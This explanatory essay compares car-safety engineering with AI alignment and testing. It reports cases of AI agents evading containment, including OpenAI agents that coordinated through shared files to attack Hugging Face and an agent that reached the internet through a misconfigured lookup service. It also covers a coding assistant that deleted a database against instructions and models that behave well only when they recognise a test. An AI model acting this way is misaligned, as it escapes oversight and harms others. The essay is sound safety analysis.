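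Christiano agreed with the most important of these claims but said he had to be clear about his own aims. He was then working on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to notice when a model produces an output for different internal reasons than usual. He said many of his technical decisions would look very odd to people who assumed he meant the kind of anomaly detection that prevents car crashes. Trying to satisfy a reviewer who made that assumption would push the research in an unhealthy direction. Others might support the work under the same false impression, and he thought it would be somewhat dishonest to let them.

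Casper, who worked mainly on interpretability, was surprised that a tool might be useful for superintelligence but not for cars. Christiano described two problems. The first was that an AI might think about the world very differently from people, and might answer their questions by predicting what a human would say instead of reporting what was true. This could be disastrous if one of its plans would fool people permanently. He thought the problem was very unlikely to be serious in cars, because engineers can find out the correct answers, such as whether a pedestrian was really there.

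The second problem was that an AI might understand that people were evaluating it, and behave differently once it believed it was free to do anything. Christiano saw no reason to expect this of a car. He also thought cars had far more pressing problems, which engineers would do better to study directly. He took a theoretical approach because researchers might not be able to study his two problems in real systems until shortly before the problems became catastrophic. He still hoped that his methods would solve a broader set of problems, and he granted that adversarial evaluation and training could plausibly serve both current products and future systems.

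Casper replied that any misaligned model has a bug, meaning some set of inputs or environments in which it does bad things. He struggled to think of a tool that could find insidious bugs but not ordinary ones. Another commenter proposed a tool for detecting whether a model is truthful, which would find nothing in a car because a car that drives badly isn't hiding an ability to drive well. Casper pointed out that the tool relied on contrastive probing, which compares a model's activations on paired inputs and need not be about truth. The two then agreed on a useful distinction between improving probing in general, which could help cars, and refining it specifically for truthfulness, which might not.

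### Which tools serve both

Casper is right that a misaligned model must misbehave somewhere, or nobody would have reason to care. But testers also have to be able to give the system an input that triggers the bad behaviour, and to recognise that behaviour when they see it. The snow team can do both by driving through snow and labelling the pedestrians. Both were easy with the CoinRun agent once someone thought of moving the coin.

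Christiano's two problems each remove one of these conditions. If an agent misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it, the tester has to create that belief. Some current models already recognise tests. If the agent's answers are wrong in ways people can't detect, a search may produce the failure without anybody noticing. The same search program could run on a car and on such an agent, but finding no failures would be much stronger evidence of safety for the car.

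The table applies this to methods the snow team might use. Its last column is for an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

| Method | Snow detector | CoinRun agent | Agent that recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied training | Helps | Helps if the coin moves | May teach it only to behave well in training |
| Alarm for unfamiliar inputs | Helps | May help if it notices the coin's position | Weak, because real tasks can look ordinary |
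| Deliberate search for failures | Helps | Helps | Helps if it can't tell the search from real use |
| Probes of internal activations | Help | Could reveal what it responds to | Promising, but need a different target |

Casper had claimed in his post that lessons from cars would help alignment, but most of his argument with Christiano was about whether alignment tools would help cars. The first could be true even if the second is not. A carmaker's methods for generating difficult scenes might be a good start on testing an agent that deceives its evaluators, even though a method for exposing that deception might be useless to the carmaker. But if cars don't have Christiano's two problems, car engineers have no reason to solve them, however successful they are.

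### What a formal mapping proves

Casper's case would be stronger if the two kinds of failure were mathematically the same. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, come closest to arguing this. They divide distribution shift into six causes and connect each to a goal in security, fairness, trustworthiness or "democracy", meaning wider access to AI research. In some cases they claim only that a method for handling the shift also serves the goal. In others they claim that the two problems have consistent definitions, so methods for either can be used on the other.

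The clearest link is with fairness. Let Φ(X) be the features that a model extracts from an input X, Y the right answer, and E the environment, for instance the hospital that an X-ray came from. To keep the model from relying on accidents of one environment, researchers try to find features for which

P(Y | Φ(X), E = e₁) = P(Y | Φ(X), E = e₂).

A risk score S is "test-fair" between two groups of people if

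P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = r₁) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = r₂).

The two conditions have the same form, with the group and score in one taking the place of the environment and features in the other. Methods that achieve one can therefore help to achieve the other.

The link with alignment takes an extra step of interpretation. Suppose a network learns to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them, then fails to recognise one on land. Liu and colleagues treat "identify the bird" as the intended objective and "identify the background" as the learned one. They count the mismatch as a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the system doesn't pursue the objective its developers trained it on. The equations show only that the network uses the background, and Liu and colleagues present the term "objective" as their interpretation. The mathematics would be the same for an agent that could plan its way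 around people who tried to stop it.

The mapping does fit CoinRun, where the right-hand end of the level corresponds to the background. It also helps explain the 2% result. Methods for finding stable features compare environments in which the misleading relationship differs, which is impossible if the coin never moves.

The snow detector belongs in a different category, which Liu and colleagues call group selection bias. This is a form of covariate shift in which the proportions of different groups change. They link it to fairness between groups, so the relevant problem with the hypothetical detector is that it does much worse on snowy images than on clear ones. They recommend importance weighting and training to reduce error on the worst-performing group. Both would help the snow team, but on this mapping its problem has no direct link to alignment. The problem at the hospital with the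 misleading X-rays has a stronger claim to such a link.

The authors also mention deceptive alignment, in which a model has learned what the intended objective is but follows it only to avoid being modified during training. Such a model hasn't mistaken one feature for another, so teaching it to find the right feature would not obviously help. Liu and colleagues describe research on the problem as mostly conceptual work, evaluation and early attempts at a remedy. They leave it to future work to apply methods from distribution shift to this problem.

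### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another way to compare the two kinds of failure is to look at the mistakes that current models make. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose two delivery robots are meant to stop at a line. The first always stops three metres past it. The second stops three metres past it half the time and three metres short the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first robot's average position is three metres past the line, so its error is all bias. The second robot's average position is on the line, so its error is all variance. The study's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first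 robot and 1 for the second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about risky AI behaviour. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This may be partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

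The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, as though they learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, but averaging can't restore a file that an agent has already deleted.

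Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI might sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, agents would fail rather like unreliable machinery, and reliability engineers would have much to contribute.

The measure does not support that step very well. A detector with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same picture. If it misses a pedestrian in snow, it will miss that pedestrian on every repeat, so its error is all bias. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin every time also has an error that is all bias. The measure therefore classifies both failures as bias rather than as a hot mess.

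In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) similarly objected that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as highly "coherent", which is not what most people mean by the word. RobertM also argued that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a tendency to do the wrong thing, and that the experiments offered almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. A second post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models tested. A third, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that "incoherence" combines problems with different causes and remedies.

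In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the "Hot Mess" researchers accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and they revised their blog post. But they defended their central result, saying that the relationship between task length and inconsistent errors was extremely robust. They also argued that measured trends predict future systems better than thought experiments do. They said their measure would count a deceptive model's errors as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted.

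On model size, they replied that greater intelligence was associated with less consistent errors in two of three comparisons. One was the artificial task, and the other was a survey in which people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations. The third, the only one to measure language models on ordinary questions, gave a mixed result.

Even the more robust finding concerns only the share of error that comes from variance, which can rise while consistent error also grows. Suppose a model's total error is 2% on short tasks, half of it from variance, and 20% on long ones, nine-tenths of it from variance. The consistent part has doubled, from 1% to 2%. Hägele and colleagues also believed that none of their tasks had a badly chosen objective to any meaningful degree. They warned that where developers do choose one, bias could come to dominate as models improve, and they recommended more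 research on reward hacking. The study gives some reason to expect accidents from long tasks, but very little reason to expect fewer systematic failures.

### How reliable agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that, over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose noticeably but reliability improved only a little. One of their twelve reliability measures is an agent's consistency over several runs of the same task. If the agent succeeds with probability p, its consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

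Consistency is useful to engineers because they can plan around a machine that always fails at the same thing. But a consistency score can't show whether an agent has the right goal. The title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) suggests that training a model to behave more uniformly may also entrench a bad tendency. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly left value alignment out of their study.

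They also kept their safety score out of the overall average. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, each time with the most severe consequences, would still score 0.99 for safety, and averaging that score with the others would hide the danger further. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It recommends judging everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result. For agents that act on the world or keep memories, it adds the requirements that they can recover from errors and that people can govern them.

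Some incidents fit both descriptions. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They treat this as unreliability. But the assistant had received the instruction, so the deletion could also count as misalignment under DeepMind's broad definition of "knowingly". An engineer could make such accidents rarer by blocking the command or requiring a person's approval, without first deciding whether they are unreliability or misalignment.

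That approach works best when the agent isn't trying to get around the block. Poor reliability alone does not explain the case that the evaluator METR examined in August 2026, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated an attack on another company's systems.

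## Whether engineering practices carry over to advanced AI

The practices that keep other dangerous machines safe might help with both cars and AI agents, even if the two fail for different reasons. Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. He counted himself among the people worried about extinction, but said that most of them had rejected those practices wholesale, which he called "one of the dumbest mistakes" ever made by such clever people. In 2022 he added that the most important task was to write a specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out how an AI should behave in each application and how much error was acceptable.

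Steven Byrnes, whom Achiam was partly addressing in 2022, replied in the 2026 essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do what the most able people do. Byrnes now researches AGI safety, but from 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a probe that flew through the sun's corona. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, could calculate its performance from a detailed model, and designed tests to expose anything the model had missed. Their organisations analysed faults and near misses in depth. Byrnes argues that nobody can yet do this for AGI, but that it is the least anyone should do before releasing AGI into the world.

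### A specification

A specification at Byrnes's old firm might require a sensor to report a quantity every few milliseconds, with noise and drift below set limits, as long as temperature and vibration stayed within range. Byrnes contrasts this with an AGI told to found and run a company as successful as Amazon. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because he and his employees only developed the idea years later. An AGI founder would likewise work on tasks nobody can yet imagine, using methods nobody has invented, and would make decisions too fast for people to check. It would be valuable because it didn't need instructions, so a complete specification would defeat the purpose of building it.

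AI companies do write specifications for current models. One commenter on the essay said that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT is writing a giant document on what the model should do in situations such as a request for a bioweapon or for medical advice. The document grows as models become more capable. The commenter broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI, but thought this experience explained why people who trust current trends more than abstract arguments find his view hard to accept. Byrnes thinks people who write such documents to prevent extinction are wasting their time.

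Other commenters replied that engineers need to specify only what an AGI must not do. One suggested starting with the law. Another recommended STAMP and STPA, Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents. An analyst using them lists unacceptable outcomes, then looks for system states in which outside events could cause them. For example, if lightning must never strike a machine, the design has to prevent the machine from being outside during a thunderstorm. The analyst does not have to predict the lightning or list everything the machine might do outdoors.

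Byrnes had anticipated this reply. He argues that a clever AGI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, the list needs only one item, "Don't do bad things", and another 300 pages add nothing. In both cases, nobody knows how to design an AGI that reliably obeys.

Engineers who write requirements for drones and delivery robots know the loophole problem well, which AI researchers call specification gaming, and assume that the machine will follow their wording in the most inconvenient way possible. That shared experience is a good reason for the two professions to work together more closely. But these engineers also limit what the machine can physically do, and Byrnes's dilemma applies only to rules that the AGI has to interpret. One commenter proposed a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers could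 build and test this switch by ordinary methods without predicting anything about the AGI inside the data centre.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems, recommend a more general version of this idea. They suggest surrounding an AI with "guards", fairly simple devices that keep a system within safe limits. The guard on a nuclear reactor needs only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and no detailed picture of the core.

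Byrnes's company-founding AGI would have to hire people, sign contracts, write software and spend money, so it is hard to decide what a guard should block. A guard that blocked all of these actions would stop the AGI from running the business, while one that stopped only payments above $10,000 would allow a dangerous purchase costing $500. Nobody knows of a few simple measurements that would distinguish a harmless company from a harmful one. Guards are more promising against specific dangers, such as an AI reaching the internet during training.

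Aviation's record also suggests that Achiam underestimated how hard it is to write a good specification. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to requirements that did not cover every hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the engineers had not accounted for a fault in a single sensor measuring the angle of the airflow.

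### A known environment

Autopilot engineers can describe the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the ways those sensors fail, and they can assume that a trained pilot is at the controls. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because safety depends on these surroundings as well as on the system.

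A foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build into their products, has no fixed environment. The developer doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to help with homework or to run a chemical plant, so the developer can't properly identify the hazards. The customer knows the setting but usually knows little about how the model works. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through some representative uses in detail. They also describe how nuclear engineers choose "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them. They concede that it may be hard to list enough such events for AI.

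Byrnes has a more difficult environment in mind, because AGIs that invented new technologies would change the world they worked in. One commenter thought engineers could still do a lot of good by making language models 99.99% reliable at much narrower tasks. Byrnes compared this to engineering cars that will only ever drive on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. A car might be 99.99% reliable there and 10% or 0% reliable at high speed in cold rain. He thinks language models are similarly reliable without being robust. They can do a specific task consistently in a specific situation, but despite years of work nobody had made one that users could not jailbreak.

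Robotaxi companies deal with this problem by keeping their cars on the equivalent of the indoor track until they trust them elsewhere. Another commenter suggested doing the same with AI, for example by confining a very capable system to proving theorems or writing software in a sealed environment. Such restricted systems can be extremely useful. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But OpenAI cited this as a reason for stricter controls on research, since researchers sometimes run models on a larger scale than the public does. Byrnes doesn't expect the restrictions to last, because an AI that could run innovative companies by itself for years would be worth far more money than one that could not.

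### No second try

Byrnes's colleagues tested parts of their solar probe for heat and radiation, but they could not test it in the sun's corona. It had to work on arrival, and it did. Byrnes expects AGI to present the same problem with much higher stakes. Developers can run some safe tests, but the first time AGIs spread around the world with a real opportunity to entrench their power, people will not be able to undo a mistake. In his view, the practices of high-reliability engineering are "the bare minimum" for making such a task "very difficult" instead of "hopeless". He suspects an AGI's specification and tests would have to concern its motivation or disposition, but he says he does not know what they would look like.

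Byrnes argues that developers cannot rely on trial and error to make advanced AI safe, even if AI improves gradually. He compares this to testing a nuclear weapon that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing one with a tenth of the yield, then one with two-tenths, does not make the full-sized test safe. He adds that the problem arises whether AGI arrives suddenly or slowly, because at some point AIs will have opportunities that no safe test could have given them.

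The analogy fits a danger that appears above some threshold without any earlier signs. Some of AI's dangers have had earlier signs. In the July 2026 attack that METR examined, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People recovered from that failure, and OpenAI rebuilt its research systems afterwards. Gradual progress therefore gives people a second try after some failures. It provides much less evidence about an agent that would seize power if it could, because an agent too weak to succeed may have no reason to try.

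Whether a failure can be reversed also depends on how well people prepare to recover from it. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to plan for failures, so that a system that goes wrong ends up in a harmless state or people can repair the damage. They note that some losses, such as the release of secret information, are permanent. For the outcomes that most worry Byrnes, recovery plans would have to take effect before the AGIs became powerful enough to resist them.

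### A model of the system, and tests against it

High-reliability engineers use tests to check their understanding of a device as well as the device itself. Suppose they calculate that a bracket will vibrate most strongly at 140 cycles per second, but in the test it does so at 155. Even if the bracket survives, they have learned that their calculation leaves out something that could matter in conditions they cannot reproduce. Tests of language models rarely work this way. If a model answers honestly in 990 of 1,000 tests, the result cannot reveal a mistake in anyone's understanding, because nobody calculated beforehand that the figure should be 990 rather than 970.

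Aviation engineers check software mostly by reviewing the code, analysing it with other programs and testing it. These fairly simple methods work because the engineers understand how the software is supposed to operate in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby say is seldom possible for behaviour a system has learned. That leaves "black box" methods, such as random testing and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, which they judge to provide very low confidence. They also object that AI companies mostly respond to a failure by adjusting the model that failed, which they compare to a "fox guarding the henhouse".

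Tests can even make matters worse if developers train a model to pass them. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* explains why. This 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the danger of superintelligence, gives the personal views of a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer. The engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A flat tyre is evident because the driver soon notices it, but a flat spare stays hidden until the driver needs it. In a refinery, a valve meant to cut off fuel in an emergency might be stuck open for years without anyone knowing, and then turn an expensive shutdown into a deadly fire.

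AI developers sometimes set up "honeypot" tests, in which a model appears to have an opportunity to gain by deceiving its trainers. If the model deceives them, the developers can see the failure and learn from it. If they then train it to pass such tests, it might become more honest, or it might become better at recognising tests and deceiving people elsewhere. In the second case, the training has hidden the failure, which the engineer finds "pretty darn terrifying". Refinery equipment doesn't pose this problem, because although someone might paint over a warning light by mistake, the valves do not learn to work only during inspections.

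Developers can keep some failures visible by not training models to hide the signs of them. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now evaluates how easy its models are to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning, so training it not to write this could hide the problem without solving it. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually attack the barriers around its training systems. Refineries similarly open and close emergency valves on a schedule to find stuck ones before an emergency.

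### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

A commenter on Byrnes's essay who builds large computer systems suggested that developers might not have to understand every model if they can arrange several so that one catches another's mistakes. A data centre would contain many AIs, and if 99.9% of them were aligned, making the whole reliable would resemble building trustworthy institutions out of imperfect people. Engineers know a good deal about redundancy, and the commenter had experience turning parts that work 99% of the time into systems that work 99.99% of the time or better.

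How much redundancy helps depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose three AIs must all approve an action, and each approves 1 dangerous action in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three will approve only 1 in a billion. But if a tenth of each AI's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a gap in shared training data, all three will approve about 1 in 10,000, which is only ten times better than a single AI. Bloomfield and Rushby are confident that using components of different designs improves reliability, but warn that the size of the improvement is very hard to establish in any particular case.

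AIs can also fail together because they communicate. In the July incident, the supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for managing software packages. A brake and its backup may share a design fault, but they don't coordinate to evade the driver's control. The commenter acknowledged a version of this problem by asking who would watch the watchmen.

Another commenter, who had worked on large cloud systems, said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement requires far greater sacrifices than the last. Developers have to spend more money, make changes more slowly, and give up features too complicated to prove correct. A company that wanted its AI to invent new lines of business would find those sacrifices especially hard.

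### Safety cases and acceptable risk

Safety-critical industries bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, want each one to include both an estimate of how safe the system is and a judgment of how confident people can be in that estimate. For example, an aircraft manufacturer might be 95% confident that a catastrophic failure will occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby think the main dangers in assurance are complacency and confirmation bias. They recommend that people writing a safety case record each doubt in it as a "defeater" and either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

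OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI says it will halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough, 日本時事新聞 reported.

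During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. This is a sensible use of the engineering practice of compensating for a weak component with a strong one. But the resulting safety case depends on containment, which engineers understand well, and provides much less information about the model's aims.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows how the parts of such a case can fail separately. OpenAI believed its training systems had no route to the internet, but an agent working on a search task found one through a misconfigured part of the system that looks up internet addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job did not stop for two and a half hours. The claim about containment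 was false, the claim about monitoring held up, and the response was slow. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It now stops a job automatically if a model reaches the internet, and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

A safety case is more convincing if outsiders can challenge it. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They provide some of the independent challenge that aviation requires. However, OpenAI set up the arrangement and chose the assessors, whereas aircraft manufacturers cannot choose their regulator.

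Even a well-tested argument needs a threshold for acceptable risk. The former ExxonMobil engineer describes how refineries place each risk on a matrix by its yearly probability and consequences. The probability might be 1 in 10 that a valve scalds a worker and 1 in 10,000 that a gas leak poisons one. The largest risk that well-run companies routinely accept from a single source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a space mission. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in 1,000,000.

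MIRI's essay bases its estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI on a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would make extinction 10 to 100 times less likely, and that a huge investment in alignment research would reduce the risk by another factor of ten. Starting from 5%, the most optimistic of these guesses would together leave a risk of 1 in 20,000, still about 17 times Compton's limit.

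The comparison is weaker than it looks. As the engineer acknowledges, the survey figure covers the whole field over an unspecified period, whereas a refinery assesses one source of risk for one year. Spread evenly over 50 years, 5% would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. A refinery's estimates also draw on records of past leaks and explosions, while the survey collected opinions about something that has never happened. The matrix can organise those opinions but can't make them more accurate. It does draw attention to residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all precautions. Refineries estimate this, but the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate.

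### Near misses and the power to stop

Organisational practices depend least on the technology, since a company can investigate a near miss without understanding every part of a neural network. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents were unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers then studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that had avoided them, and called these "high-reliability organisations". *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises their findings. These organisations study near misses and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They hold frequent adversarial reviews, practise responding to surprises, always keep a small group aware of the whole operation, and let anyone raise an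 alarm and halt the work.

Dietterich, a computer scientist, drew three lessons for AI. First, designers should aim for combinations of people and machines that work as high-reliability organisations. Second, nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot reach that standard. For example, police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but also had 2,451 false alarms. Staff with enough time could check every alarm, but an officer wearing a camera in a gunfight could not. Third, AI systems should monitor the people around them for complacency and overconfidence, and have the power to halt operations. This proposal suits a ship's defence system better than an agent whose aims nobody can verify, which could misuse that power.

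OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. According to 日本時事新聞, it investigates any breach of its safeguards, whether or not it causes harm. Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and an internal safety group decides when people disagree. This is a weaker power than being able to halt the work. But the company's response in September was close to what Dietterich describes, since it stopped its most important training for 11 days because of some questions to a chatbot.

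Byrnes doubts that AI companies can keep this up, because he thinks they lack the ability, culture and time for high-reliability engineering, and generally even the desire to do it. The September pause is evidence against the strongest form of that claim, though it came only two months after a much more serious failure had embarrassed the company.

### Safety leads in teams of AI agents

The lessons of high-reliability organisations may also apply to teams made up entirely of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were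 told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

The agents could not meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, and a budget of $1,000 per patient covered treatment for only 14. Even a perfect program would miss half the cases if it stayed within budget. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

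Programs written by teams of AI agents missed more sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, which means 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

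Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points.

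This evidence is good but not conclusive. Another Claude model judged the behaviours from transcripts after the researchers had told it each program's final results. Knowing the results could have led it to look harder for negligence in runs that had gone badly, although it had to support each judgment with a quotation. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

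In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document for the whole system, then named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams into the range of single agents. Several of the other measures resemble the practices Dietterich described.

| High-reliability practice | Closest measure in the teams | Effect on the sepsis gap |
|---|---|---|
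| A small group watches the whole operation | One coder is safety lead | Effective for three models, uneven for two |
| Anyone can act on a danger | Every coder is responsible for the system's safety | Did not close it |
| Frequent adversarial review | Reviewers check each part for safety problems | Did not close it |
| News of anomalies spreads widely | Group chat | Partly closed it for two models |

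The human practices may still be useful for AI despite these failures. On an aircraft carrier, people learn over years that their superiors will thank them for raising an alarm, whereas the coders had only a few sentences in a prompt. Dietterich also recommended combining diverse models so they wouldn't all make the same mistake, but every team in the experiment used copies of one model. Still, the results suggest that, at least for current models, responsibility has to belong to a particular agent with the power to act on it.

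When the researchers had agents write consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent. But all the agents in these experiments were cooperative. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents readily communicated and took initiative, and a lead with authority over the others could have made the attack more effective if it had shared their aim.

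## What testing can show about rare failures

Suppose a company gives its office agent 3,000 tasks and the agent never deletes a file it should have kept. The true rate of bad deletions could still be above zero. Reliability engineers have a simple way to calculate how high it could be, but the method relies on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

### The rule of three

Say the agent makes a bad deletion on each task with probability p. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

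exp(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, n tests with no bad deletions give a 95% confidence upper bound of 3/n on the true rate of bad deletions. If the true rate were higher, the tests would have produced at least one bad deletion more than 95% of the time. For the company, 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 1 in 1,000.

If customers use the agent a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 bad deletions a day. The company would need 3 million clean tests to show that the average is below one a day, and about 1.1 billion to show that it is below one a year. Real use provides evidence much faster than testing, and a single clean day lowers the bound to 3 in a million. But this works only if somebody notices the failures. If customers report half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in a million. Real use is also a bad way to learn about irreversible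 failures.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to do this.

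A car can be safer than a human driver and still fail this test. A car as dangerous as a human driver would cause three deaths in 275 million miles on average, so it would have a 5% chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74% of the time. A car that causes one death may still be as safe as a human driver, but showing this would take about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until large numbers of the cars were already on the road.

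Common failures are easier to measure. The human drivers in the insurance institute's comparison with Waymo had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so about 740,000 crash-free miles could show that a self-driving car has a lower rate. An engineer might then estimate its death rate by assuming that the same share of crashes is fatal for self-driving cars and human drivers. That estimate would be far too low for a car that almost never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at night.

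### Independence, updates and the conditions of use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the tests come from the conditions in which people will use it.

Running the same task many times doesn't provide many independent trials. The AI evaluator METR usually runs an agent several times on each task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding that the runs agreed for 83% of METR's combinations of agent and task, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

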